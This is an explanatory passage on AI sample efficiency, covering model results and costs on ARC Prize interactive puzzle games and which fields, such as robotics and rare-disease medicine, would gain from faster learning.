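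Zeng and colleagues went further by making models play "like physicists". The model writes the rules it has inferred as a computer program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and then uses it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35% without changing its weights. The figure is somewhat generous because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They could also have adjusted their method to the public games, which anyone can play. Even so, existing methods took a released model from far below the average tester's score to far above it.

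The exhaustion claim should rule out this kind of gain. Companies had tried their best models on the test as soon as it appeared, and the models scored below 1%. Those models could do much better, but only after someone built a suitable way to store and test what they learned. The neglect lasted only about four months, much less time than in computer Go.

By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra could use its experience very efficiently. In a set-up that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI could complete the games. Astra still scored 96.7% in this set-up with its reasoning setting turned off, so extra thinking on each move doesn't explain the result.

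Astra cost much more per game than a human player. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and covered at most the 110 non-public games, which averages at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

Quick learning from context has closed the gap between a released model and an adult on this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize acknowledges that the puzzles are unusually tidy, with fixed rules and a definite end. Real work has neither, and the related model GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

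### Fields where better sample efficiency would matter most

Better sample efficiency would change little in programming or mathematics, where a computer can generate and check millions of attempts. It would matter much more in fields where data is scarce or each trial is slow or expensive. Suppose an AI system needs a million trials to learn a skill, and a new method cuts this to 10,000. The figures below are invented.

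| Where the trials take place | Time per trial | Time to learn now | Time after a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator | A thousandth of a second | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| One robot | 1 minute | Almost 2 years | 1 week |
| One laboratory | 1 day | 2,700 years | 27 years |

Robotics would probably gain the most. Patel points out that people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training, so the hardware is not the main obstacle. Because AI lacks a person's ability to learn, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry or pick up dishes.

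Running many robots or AI agents at once can partly make up for slow learning. A company with 100 robots could collect the million trials in a week with existing methods. A commenter on Patel's essay extends this to AI agents in general, arguing that even if they need a thousand times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies working together could still learn a new job faster. But this fails where nobody can run many trials at once. The commenter's example is winning a war, since no one can send copies into a thousand different wars. Medicine has a similar problem with rare diseases, because there are few patients to learn from.

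A hundredfold gain in sample efficiency might not come from a single discovery. Tenfold gains like the one from Q Labs would affect different fields at different times. In the example, a tenfold gain would cut one robot's learning time from almost two years to ten weeks, which might be enough to make a product worthwhile. The laboratory would still need 270 years, but its work could improve suddenly much later, when further gains or a good simulator made the number of trials manageable.
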